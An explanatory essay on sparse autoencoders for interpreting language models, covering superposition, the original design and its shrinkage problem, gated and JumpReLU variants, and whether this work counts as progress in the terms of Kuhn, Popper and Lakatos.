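# Sparse autoencoder variants, 2023–2025: cumulative progress or refinement of an untested method?

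## What is a sparse autoencoder meant to find?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates that activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing the model represents, such as Arabic script or a court citation. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Two papers established it for language models in 2023, and over the next two years researchers published many modified versions, mostly to fix some defect in the original. Whether these fixes amounted to progress depends on what the original was meant to do and what its builders assumed.

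### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Pythia-70M, a small open model common in this research, passes 512 numbers per token from layer to layer. Geometrically, an activation is an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

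In some layers, each number is the output of a single unit, called a neuron. Researchers can sometimes interpret such a layer by working out what each neuron responds to, but more often the neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

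The usual explanation of what a sparse autoencoder finds starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more features than a layer has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how this can work. Two features each take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently, and the layer has one dimension. The layer stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so it holds the first value minus the second. A positive number means the first feature is present, a negative number means the second is, and zero means neither is. This reading is wrong only when both features occur at once and cancel, which happens with probability p².

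If each feature appears on one token in a hundred (p = 0.01), the shared scheme fails on one token in ten thousand. Reserving the dimension for the first feature would mean missing the second on one token in a hundred. The expected squared error is 2p², or 0.0002, for the shared scheme and 0.01 for the reserved one. This advantage depends on the features being rare, and it vanishes once p reaches one half. It also depends on how the layer is read. The best purely linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, because it cannot discard values whose sign belongs to the other feature.

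Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular features are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap.

### From toy networks to dictionary learning

Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that networks can learn such schemes on their own during training. They generated artificial inputs in which every feature was known. Each feature was zero most of the time and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. They trained a small network to compress these inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network's last step was a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

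With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how rare the features were. When all of them were common, it gave the two most important features a dimension each, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times in five), it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, as in the example above. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The changes between storing a feature alone, storing it in superposition and dropping it were abrupt. A version of the network without the ReLU never used superposition, because every overlap then reduced accuracy. The ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues also showed that small networks could compute with features held in superposition, by training some to calculate absolute values. They thought it very unclear how much of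 this would carry over to real networks.

If superposition does occur in real models, existing mathematics could help recover the directions involved. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, and work on compressed sensing shows that a long vector can often be reconstructed from a much shorter projection if most of its entries are zero. Finding the directions themselves from a large set of activations is called sparse coding or dictionary learning, a problem long studied in vision research. Elhage and colleagues listed it among the ways to deal with superposition, but warned that nobody would know how many directions to look for and that the computation would be enormous for a large model.

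Their main alternative was to train models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this but gave it up because neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. A language model gets a lower loss when a neuron represents two features ambiguously than when it represents one cleanly and leaves out the other. Dictionary learning leaves the model unchanged. In an encouraging early test, described in Conjecture's interim report *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge built artificial activations from known features and found, contrary to some of their expectations, that a very simple autoencoder could identify those features.

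Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms but chose the autoencoder, partly because it scales to billions of activations and partly because it is weaker. Its one-layer encoder resembles the model's own layers, whereas a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model cannot access.

### The original design

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into a much longer list of mostly zero values, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximate activation. Each entry in the long list is a latent. (Many papers call latents "features", which assumes the answer to the question of whether they match anything in the model.) In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, whose baseline follows Bricken and colleagues closely, the two steps are

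$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the activation, f(x) the list of latent values and x̂ the reconstruction. The W's are matrices and the b's are constant offsets, and training sets all of them. Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction belonging to one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

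$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most latents to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but they penalize the sum instead because a count changes only in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The decoder columns must keep length 1 during training. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every latent value and lengthening every decoder column to match.

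A simple two-dimensional autoencoder has four latents, whose directions are right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The encoder uses the same four directions with an offset of −0.1 on each, the decoder offset is zero, and λ is 0.2. For the activation (2, −1), the encoder computes 2, −2, −1 and 1, which the offset lowers to 1.9, −2.1, −1.1 and 0.9. The ReLU leaves 1.9, 0, 0 and 0.9, so "right" and "down" are active. The decoder adds 1.9 × (1, 0) to 0.9 × (0, −1) and returns (1.9, −0.9). The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.56, for a loss of 0.58. A perfect reconstruction, with latent values of 2 and 1, would have a loss of 0.60. Minimizing the loss therefore favors a reconstruction that is slightly too small. This bias is called shrinkage, and the first architectural variants were designed to remove it.

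Three numbers recur in nearly every later comparison. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token; on the single activation above it is 2. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations survives the round trip. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives it as

$$1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)}$$

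where j runs over the entries of the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a constant guess scores 0.

Loss recovered measures how well an SAE's reconstructions preserve the language model's predictions. Researchers replace the real activations with the SAE's output, run the rest of the model, and measure how much its next-token prediction loss rises. They score the result on a scale where 0% means the loss is as high as when the activations are replaced with zeros, and 100% means it doesn't rise at all. If a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 5.0 with zeros and 3.2 with reconstructions, the loss recovered is 90%.

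Plotting either fidelity measure against L0 shows the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, which became the main way to judge new architectures. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, treats a good trade-off as necessary but not sufficient, since small improvements in it don't necessarily mean better latents.

### The two founding papers

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M. They scored interpretability automatically. GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent from passages on which it was active, GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's values on other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real values. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the best of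 them covered the number 5 along with some names and nouns. On average, latents scored higher than single neurons, random directions, and the components found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis, though the clear lead in early layers almost disappeared in the last layer.

They also tested whether latents affect behaviour by editing the model's activations so that it would complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to ___" with a different name. A given effect took fewer and smaller edits along latent directions than along principal components. But replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions at one layer of Pythia-70M raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are, from 25 to 40.

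Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a smaller language model in more depth. It had one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 most closely. Its best-known latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, rising to 98% when it is strongly active. No neuron responds in a similar way. Fixing the latent at a high value made the model write Arabic script. The latents examined in this detail were hand-picked, so Adam Jermyn, a co-author, also rated a wider sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could form no hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

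The 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss, and a dictionary of 131,072 recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues urged caution about such percentages because they expected each further gain to need more and more latents. They had also looked for a single metric for judging whether an SAE was working, but found none satisfactory. Instead, they relied on reading latents by hand, checking how often latents fired, measuring reconstruction error and testing on toy data.

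### Three premises

Both papers, and nearly all later variants, rest on three assumptions that experiments can test separately. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They make similar distinctions and observe that success by one criterion does not imply success by another.

The format premise is that a language model's activations are sparse sums of one-dimensional feature directions. Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that neural networks widely represent features as directions, and they built their toy models to do so. A low reconstruction error cannot confirm the premise because, as Shi and colleagues note, an SAE still returns a reconstruction when the features have some other shape.

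The recovery premise is that an SAE trained to reconstruct activations sparsely will find those directions. Cunningham and colleagues wanted the dictionary to contain, for every feature of the network, a direction close to it. The loss doesn't measure whether it does, and the true features are known only in artificial data, not in a language model. The recovery premise could therefore be false even where the format premise is true, if training settles on a different dictionary that is equally sparse and accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

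The usefulness premise is that latents help people explain, detect or change what a model does. Bricken and colleagues hoped to monitor networks for particular latents and to change behaviour predictably. Cunningham and colleagues described a distant goal of using a complete list of a model's features to help guarantee that the model will not deceive anyone. This premise may hold even if the others are false. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be worth having even if part of the model's computation did not fit the superposition picture. But if a simpler method does the same job equally well, the usefulness premise can be false even when the others are true.

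## What would make this work normal science, and what would count as progress?

Researchers who propose a better SAE usually take the format and recovery premises for granted and try to reduce the error. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time solving problems inside a framework they do not test, and that science advances quickly because they work this way. He called this normal science. The philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos thought that such work could also fail to make progress, and each proposed a way to tell whether it was succeeding.

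### Exemplars and puzzles

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely for what a research community shares. Margaret Masterman counted at least 21 senses of it in her essay for *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave (1970). The narrowest sense is the exemplar, a concrete piece of solved research that newcomers study and imitate. Kuhn found exemplars in textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises. He observed that scientists can agree that a problem has been solved while disagreeing about why the solution works. Masterman went further and argued that a paradigm can guide research before any theory exists.

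The two SAE papers of 2023 fit this description, since other researchers could copy their procedure without agreeing on what a feature is.

Kuhn defines a puzzle as a problem that is sure to have a solution and has rules about which solutions count. A random handful of pieces from two jigsaw boxes isn't a puzzle, because the pieces may not fit together. A child who scatters the pieces of a proper jigsaw into a pretty pattern hasn't solved it, because the rules require every piece to interlock. Kuhn thought that many pressing problems, such as curing cancer, might not be puzzles.

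Shrinkage was a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, a problem with an expected solution and fairly clear rules for reaching it. Researchers knew that the L1 penalty caused shrinkage, so they had good reason to expect that some other penalty or activation function would remove it. A solution had to keep the encoder, the decoder and the sparse list of latents, and reconstruct activations better at the same L0. Whether language models have discrete features at all is not a puzzle in this sense, because they may not have any.

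### Why a failure counts against the researcher

When a puzzle goes unsolved, scientists normally blame the person working on it. Kuhn wrote in his essay for the 1970 volume that it is "the individual scientist rather than current theory which is tested". In one of his examples, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth, remained only half the observed motion for sixty years after Newton's first calculation. A few people proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravitation, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750, Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was fine and the mathematics had been wrong.

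By the same logic, a researcher whose latents make no sense will suspect the learning rate, the penalty or the size of the dictionary long before suspecting that the features don't exist. Kuhn's account therefore predicts that scientists in a working field will leave its premises largely untested, which is not yet a fault. He thought this habit was useful because scientists who stop to examine every discrepancy seldom finish anything, and because only someone who knows precisely what to expect can notice that something has gone wrong.

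Setting discrepancies aside can also be a mistake. Newton's theory gave a slightly wrong motion for Mercury, and astronomers set the discrepancy aside as they had with the moon. This time the theory was wrong, and the discrepancy was resolved only by Einstein's general relativity. Kuhn doubted that any general rule could identify in advance which discrepancies deserve close attention.

### Anomaly and crisis

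An anomaly is a result that the framework gave researchers no reason to expect. Kuhn thought it could be the same kind of problem as an ordinary puzzle. Copernicus saw evidence against Ptolemy's astronomy in the same mismatches that other astronomers treated as problems still to be solved. An anomaly is more likely to cause a crisis if it threatens a basic principle of the framework, blocks an application that people need, or outlasts a long effort to remove it. Usually several of these conditions hold at once. For example, astronomers before Copernicus had struggled for centuries with Ptolemy's errors, which also hindered calendar reform.

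In a crisis, partial solutions multiply and researchers stop agreeing on what the framework is. Kuhn's best example is the phlogiston theory, which held that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. By the early 1770s, the theory had almost as many versions as there were chemists studying gases. Kuhn called this proliferation a very usual symptom of crisis.

The long list of SAE variants could be a sign of either healthy puzzle-solving or breakdown. Whether the variants still share rules is a better guide than how many there are. Kuhn held that puzzle-solving requires a community to agree on when a puzzle has been solved. Variants that all rebuild activations from sparse latents and are compared on the same plot of fidelity against L0 look like rival solutions to one puzzle. If their inventors no longer accept that plot as a test, or no longer assume that features are single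 directions, the variants resemble the competing versions of phlogiston theory more closely.

Kuhn described three ways a crisis can end: normal science solves the problem after all, researchers shelve it for a later generation, or a new framework replaces the old one. He also insisted that scientists never abandon a framework until they have another to replace it.

### Three standards of progress

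Kuhn believed in scientific progress, but he defined it modestly. In a postscript to his book, he wrote that later theories are better than earlier ones at solving puzzles, judged by criteria such as the accuracy of their numerical predictions and the number of problems they solve. He denied that they come closer to describing what is "really there".

By Kuhn's standard, any SAE that reconstructs activations better at the same L0 is some progress. But the recovery premise is a claim about what the network really contains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that explanations in this field should refer to real entities, be open to refutation, and match the network's intermediate steps as well as its output. SAEs could keep improving for years by Kuhn's standard without meeting these criteria.

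In "Normal Science and its Dangers", Popper objected more broadly. He granted that normal science exists and thanked Kuhn for pointing it out, but he considered it a danger to science. He called the normal scientist "a person one ought to be sorry for", who had learned to apply a technique without asking why it worked. He also denied that such scientists were typical, pointing out that three kinds of theory about the nature of matter had competed since antiquity and that the argument between them had been fruitful.

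Popper thought scientists need some dogmatism, because if they drop a theory at the first difficulty, they never find out what it can do. He mainly objected to the idea that people can argue rationally only inside a shared framework, and thought they could examine the framework itself whenever they chose. Kuhn replied that constant debate over fundamentals is typical of philosophy, and that a test that grows out of a puzzle is harder to evade because everyone has already agreed what a solution would look like.

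If Popper is right, SAE researchers did not have to wait for a crisis to test their premises, and Cunningham and colleagues began doing so in 2023 by comparing latents with random directions. Kuhn's answer explains why such a test carries more weight when it uses measures that researchers already accept.

Lakatos sought a position between the two. He agreed with Kuhn that scientists can reasonably keep a theory despite contrary evidence, but he wanted an objective way to judge whether their persistence was producing progress. He described a research programme as having a hard core of assumptions that its members agree not to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. For SAEs, the format and recovery premises are the natural candidates for the hard core, while the penalty, activation function and dictionary width belong to the belt.

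Lakatos judged a theory's whole series of versions rather than any single one. A series is progressive if each version keeps the successes of the one before and predicts something new, and if at least some of these predictions turn out to be true. By "new" he meant a fact that earlier knowledge made improbable or even ruled out. A series that only absorbs failures after they occur is degenerating. His model of a progressive series was Newton's work on the planets, which began with a single point-like planet moving around a fixed point-like sun. Newton then let both bodies move, added more planets, gave them size, and finally included the planets' pull on one another. He foresaw most of these steps rather than being forced into them by data.

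This standard was designed for theories, and although an SAE is a tool, the standard can still apply because each SAE design relies on assumptions about what there is to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using any SAE means accepting the format premise. They add that choosing a TopK or JumpReLU SAE, both of which discard small latent values, also means assuming that a latent's value is seldom both small and important. Experiments can check the consequences of such assumptions.

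Lakatos also recommended leniency towards young programmes, and asked only that new predictions succeed now and then. In 1815, the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements were whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas declared the idea baseless. Half a century later, physicists in Ernest Rutherford's circle found that chemically identical atoms can differ in mass, so the chemists had been measuring the average weights of mixtures. Two years of SAE research is a short time by comparison. However, the answer came from a different line of research, not from Prout's followers.

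### Sharkey's account of waves and crisis

Lee Sharkey, who helped run the early test of SAEs on artificial data, has made the most detailed attempt to apply Kuhn to this field. In the blog post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), he argues that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm because it inherited one from neuroscience and connectionism, the study of the mind through artificial neural networks.

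Interpretability researchers took from there the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be added together in the same neurons. Their methods are also similar to those of neuroscience. They look for the inputs that most excite a neuron, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with living brains in 1959, and they switch off parts of a network, as neuroscientists do by cooling or burning tissue. The typical discoveries are similar too. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021. Sparse coding was also well known in neuroscience by the 1990s. If Sharkey is right, the format premise is older than SAEs, and researchers carried it over to language models along with the rest of the framework.

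Within this larger paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two smaller ones, which he calls waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers tried to show that neural networks contained interpretable structure, mostly by studying single neurons in image classifiers. Polysemantic neurons brought that wave to a crisis. Neuroscientists had known for years about a similar phenomenon, which they called "mixed selectivity", so Sharkey thinks the crisis arose partly because the field had not borrowed enough from neuroscience.

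The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, and SAEs became its main tool. Shrinkage, one of the anomalies SAEs introduced, prompted what Sharkey calls a flurry of work on solutions, which in Kuhn's terms was puzzle-solving. Other anomalies remained. Features had no satisfactory definition, latents tended to split or absorb one another as dictionaries grew, and results on practical tasks were mixed. By mid-2025, Sharkey felt that a crisis had begun and that a disappointing set of practical tests published that year had been the deciding factor.

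The diagnosis matches Kuhn's description in that the anomalies affect the field's most basic concept and hinder its applications. The evidence that researchers had lost confidence is weaker. Sharkey describes a feeling he had formed over a few months, warns that the post is "vague and handwavy", and acknowledges that some colleagues were still content with the second wave and doing good work in it. His team was also developing a possible successor, parameter decomposition, which breaks down a network's weights instead of its activations.

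### Does the field have a paradigm?

Many people in the field would say that it doesn't have a paradigm yet. Kuhn also described periods like this. Before Benjamin Franklin, students of electricity worked with several competing theories, none of which explained all the known effects. They still made discoveries. According to Kuhn, some of them thought electricity was a fluid and tried to bottle it, and so took the first steps towards the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge.

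Sharkey concedes that the field could fairly be called pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning, because it has had to fight for recognition there and is still establishing an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices.

In a reply to the post, Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, agreed that the field had inherited its framework from neuroscience but was more pessimistic about it. Because language models are far easier to experiment on than brains, Shai took the field's limited progress as weak evidence that the framework is wrong. To show that parameter decomposition was not so different from what came before, Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's description of it and found that the argument read just as well. Shai also suspected that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic mean that it has no good paradigm. Sharkey answered that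 he had not presented parameter decomposition as a new paradigm and was unsure whether the label should change what anyone does.

The other reply came from the commenter TsviBT, who asked what word people should use instead for a field with no remotely satisfactory way to start on its most important questions. The complaint is fair, because a field can have a shared way of working, as Kuhn requires, and still lack one that suits its goals.

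Much of this dispute doesn't need to be settled for SAEs. Whether or not interpretability as a whole is normal science, the researchers who built SAE variants shared exemplars, an objective and a plot for comparing results. That is enough to make much of their work normal science in Kuhn's sense, but it doesn't show whether the work achieved anything beyond better scores.

### Four checks on the evidence

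The arguments of Kuhn, Popper and Lakatos suggest four questions to ask of the SAE variants and of the experiments that tested them.

One test of progress is whether later variants kept the gains of earlier ones. Lakatos required a new theory to explain whatever its predecessor had explained, within the limits of measurement error. Kuhn recounts that Ptolemaic astronomers could always remove a given discrepancy by adjusting their system of circles, but an error corrected in one place tended to reappear in another, and the system's complexity grew much faster than its accuracy. An SAE that fixes feature absorption but reconstructs activations much worse than its predecessor may have moved the problem in the same way.

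Improvements should also appear on measures that nobody optimised. Training pushes an SAE towards low error and few active latents, so better scores on those two quantities show mainly that the optimisation worked. Popper asked for independent tests, which for SAEs could include finding known features in artificial data or helping with a practical task. A measure stops being independent once researchers tune their designs to it. The size of the gain matters too, because with enough test data even a trivial difference between two SAEs will be statistically significant. Lakatos cited a similar complaint by the psychologist Paul Meehl, that more precise experiments make it harder for a theory to pass a test in physics but easier in psychology.

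A repair deserves further credit if it led to a new prediction that succeeded. Lakatos remarked that someone who has seen one white swan learns little from seeing another, and we likewise learn little when a variant repeats its improvement on one more language model. A bolder prediction could concern the different dictionaries that two SAEs can learn from the same activations. If a researcher attributed this to a particular defect, they could test whether SAEs without the defect agree more closely, as they should if the explanation is right. Lakatos expected such successes only occasionally, so the fair test is whether the series of variants as a whole has produced any.

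Could any result have counted against the premises themselves? The format premise would be in doubt if important features turned out not to be single directions. The recovery premise would be in doubt if SAEs missed features that experimenters had planted, or scored just as well where there was nothing to find. Lakatos thought a useful test compares a theory with a rival as well as with the data. For the usefulness premise, the obvious rival is a simpler method that does the same job. Popper wanted scientists to state in advance which observations would refute their theories. Otherwise, a researcher can always blame a bad result on the training run.

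## How did gated and JumpReLU SAEs correct the original penalty?

The L1 penalty of the original SAE keeps most latents at zero, but it also makes the active ones too small. In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind published two designs that avoid this, first the gated SAE and then the JumpReLU SAE. Both determine whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is.

### Shrinkage in a single latent

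Suppose that a latent's direction matches a feature exactly. The feature is present with strength a, and the latent takes a value z, which cannot be negative. The loss is

$$L(z) = (a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Its derivative is −2(a − z) + λ, which equals zero when

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With a = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best value is 0.8. The penalty subtracts the same 0.2 from every feature, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. A feature of strength 0.3 shrinks to 0.1, and one of strength 0.2 or less becomes zero.

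*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derives a version of this result and tests for the effect in Pythia-70M. In five of the six layers, the SAE's reconstructions were on average 11% to 16% shorter than the original activations. Statisticians had known about the problem for decades. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) traces it to Tibshirani's 1996 paper on the Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty.

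Lowering λ does not solve the problem, because λ/2 is also the threshold below which the latent stays off. Suppose overlapping features produce a reading of 0.15 when this one is absent. Keeping the latent at zero then requires λ to be at least 0.3, which reduces a real feature of strength 1 to 0.85 or less. With λ = 0.04, the real feature comes out as 0.98, but the false reading comes out as 0.13, so the latent counts as active. Reconstruction improves but L0 rises, so the trade-off between them is no better. A ReLU encoder has the same problem, since it can ignore small readings only by subtracting an offset that also reduces large ones.

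Multiplying the latent by a constant afterwards doesn't fully undo the shrinkage either. If the penalty reduces a feature of strength 1 to 0.8 and a feature of strength 2 to 1.8, a factor of 1.25 restores the first to 1 but raises the second to 2.25.

### Early repairs

Wright and Sharkey still got some benefit from rescaling. They froze a trained SAE's encoder, gave each latent its own scaling factor and trained these factors without the penalty. This lowered the squared error by 6% and removed 16% of the rise in perplexity that the SAE caused. Retraining the decoder as well brought the figures to 9% and 24%. Statisticians had used a similar remedy for the Lasso, letting it select the variables and then refitting the regression without the penalty.

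Wright and Sharkey's formula also predicted that weak features would need the most scaling up and that how often a feature was active would make no difference. Weak features did need the most scaling, but latents that were active more often also needed more, even after they controlled for strength. The one-latent derivation therefore doesn't fully describe what happens in a real SAE.

Other researchers changed the penalty. The post *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* reports lower error with fewer active latents after replacing each latent's value in the penalty with its square root, which grows more slowly. A team at Anthropic tried a tanh penalty, which levels off and so stops shrinking strongly active latents. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), loss recovered at a given L0 improved, often by a wide margin, but the latents became much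 harder to interpret. The team traced this to very frequently active latents, some of them active on more than 10% of inputs, and set the idea aside after failing to eliminate them. Very frequent latents appeared again in later designs.

### The gated SAE

The gated SAE keeps the L1 penalty but limits what it can distort. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their paper, split the encoder into two paths:

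$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbf{1}\big[W_{gate}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{gate} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{mag}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{mag}\big)$$

The gating path, on the left, gives each latent a 1 or a 0. The magnitude path gives it a value, and the encoder multiplies the two lists entry by entry (⊙). In the earlier example, a gate offset of −0.5 and a magnitude offset of zero would solve the problem, because a reading of 1 would open the gate and stay 1, while the false reading of 0.15 would leave the gate shut and become 0.

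Separate matrices for the two paths would double the size of the encoder, so the paths share their weights. Each row of the magnitude matrix is the matching row of the gating matrix multiplied by a learned positive number. For each latent, both paths therefore use the same direction but have their own scale and offset, which adds only two parameters per latent to the original design.

The gate is hard to train because its output jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues work instead with the gate's reading before the jump, π_gate(x), and minimise a loss with three terms:

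$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat x(\tilde f(x)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{gate}(x)) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat x_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{gate}(x))) \rVert_2^2$$

The first term of the gated SAE's loss is the usual reconstruction error. The second applies the L1 penalty to the gating path only. The third, an auxiliary loss, trains the gate's pre-activations to reconstruct the activation on their own. Rohin Shah, a co-author, explained online that without this third term, the gate's only gradient would come from the penalty, so training would push the gate to stay closed.

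The gate's values still shrink, as in an ordinary SAE, but this does little harm because the encoder uses only their sign. The auxiliary loss uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it cannot alter the dictionary. Reconstruction got worse when the team unfroze the decoder for this loss.

### Where the improvement came from

The auxiliary loss adds about 50% to the compute for each training step, so the team gave the ordinary SAEs dictionaries 50% wider to keep the comparison fair. They trained both kinds on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B, covering several layers of the larger models and three places within each layer. The gated SAEs gave better reconstructions at a given L0 almost everywhere, with one exception in Gemma-7B reported in an appendix. At many sites they needed about half the L0 to recover the same loss.

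Gated SAEs also removed shrinkage. The length ratios that Wright and Sharkey reported overstate shrinkage, because an imperfect reconstruction should be somewhat shorter than the original. If two arrows have the same length but point in slightly different directions, shortening one brings its tip closer to the other's. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead calculated the single factor by which to rescale the reconstructions to bring them closest to the originals. Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher, found a mistake in their first formula. With the corrected formula, the gated SAEs still needed almost no rescaling, while the ordinary SAEs needed more as λ increased.

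Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of the gated SAE's gain over an ordinary SAE. On the one-layer model, the team froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and trained a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to the gated SAE remained. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar result with TopK, a design that fixes the number of active latents in advance. They kept the same latents active in an ordinary SAE and recalculated the best value for each, which closed only part of the gap to TopK.

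Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that gated SAEs learn better directions in both the encoder and the decoder. The recovery premise concerns the decoder's directions, called the dictionary, which are meant to match the model's features. To compare dictionaries alone, the researchers discarded the encoders and chose the latents with a slower search algorithm. Gated dictionaries did better at most levels of sparsity, but the best gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ordinary one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the encoder choosing latents well, and less from the dictionary being closer to the model's features.

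The best ordinary dictionary in that test came from an SAE trained with about 100 active latents, even when the search algorithm could use only 30. In an update before the gated paper, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had already noticed that dictionaries trained at a high L0 were better even for sparse reconstructions. This is awkward for a method that trains for sparsity to find the right directions, though reconstruction error does not show which dictionary is closer to the true features.

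The team also checked whether people found the new latents easier to understand. Twelve raters, five for Pythia and seven for Gemma, judged 342 latents without knowing which kind of SAE they came from. All were authors or colleagues with experience of such work. They scored each latent 0 for uninterpretable, 1 for maybe and 2 for interpretable. Gated latents averaged 0.13 points higher (interval 0 to 0.26), and a one-sided test fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Nearly all of the difference came from one of the three kinds of site, the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks, where gated latents scored 0.40 higher. The study gives no clear evidence of a general gain in interpretability, but it suggests that better reconstruction had not made the latents less interpretable, whereas it had with the tanh penalty.

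### ProLU and the missing gradient

While the DeepMind team was working on gating, Glen Taggart (2024) developed ProLU, a simpler way to separate the two decisions. ProLU passes a reading through unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Taggart wanted a latent's output to stay proportional to the strength of its feature. An ordinary latent with an offset can be exactly right at only one strength, as in the rescaling example above.

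The threshold has no gradient, so Taggart trained with two substitute gradients of his own and kept the L1 penalty. The idea had precedents, and a commenter pointed out that an almost identical activation function had appeared in one of the commenter's own papers ten years earlier. One of the substitute gradients worked well, but Taggart was unsure why. He suspected that it might have helped less because it kept proportions than because it happened to point towards a lower L0. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, ProLU beat the ordinary SAE but not the gated or TopK designs.

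### How JumpReLU trains a threshold

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used the same kind of threshold but dropped the L1 penalty. Their activation function, JumpReLU, returns a reading z unchanged when it is above θ and returns zero when it is below. Each latent has its own positive θ, which training adjusts. The loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

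$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

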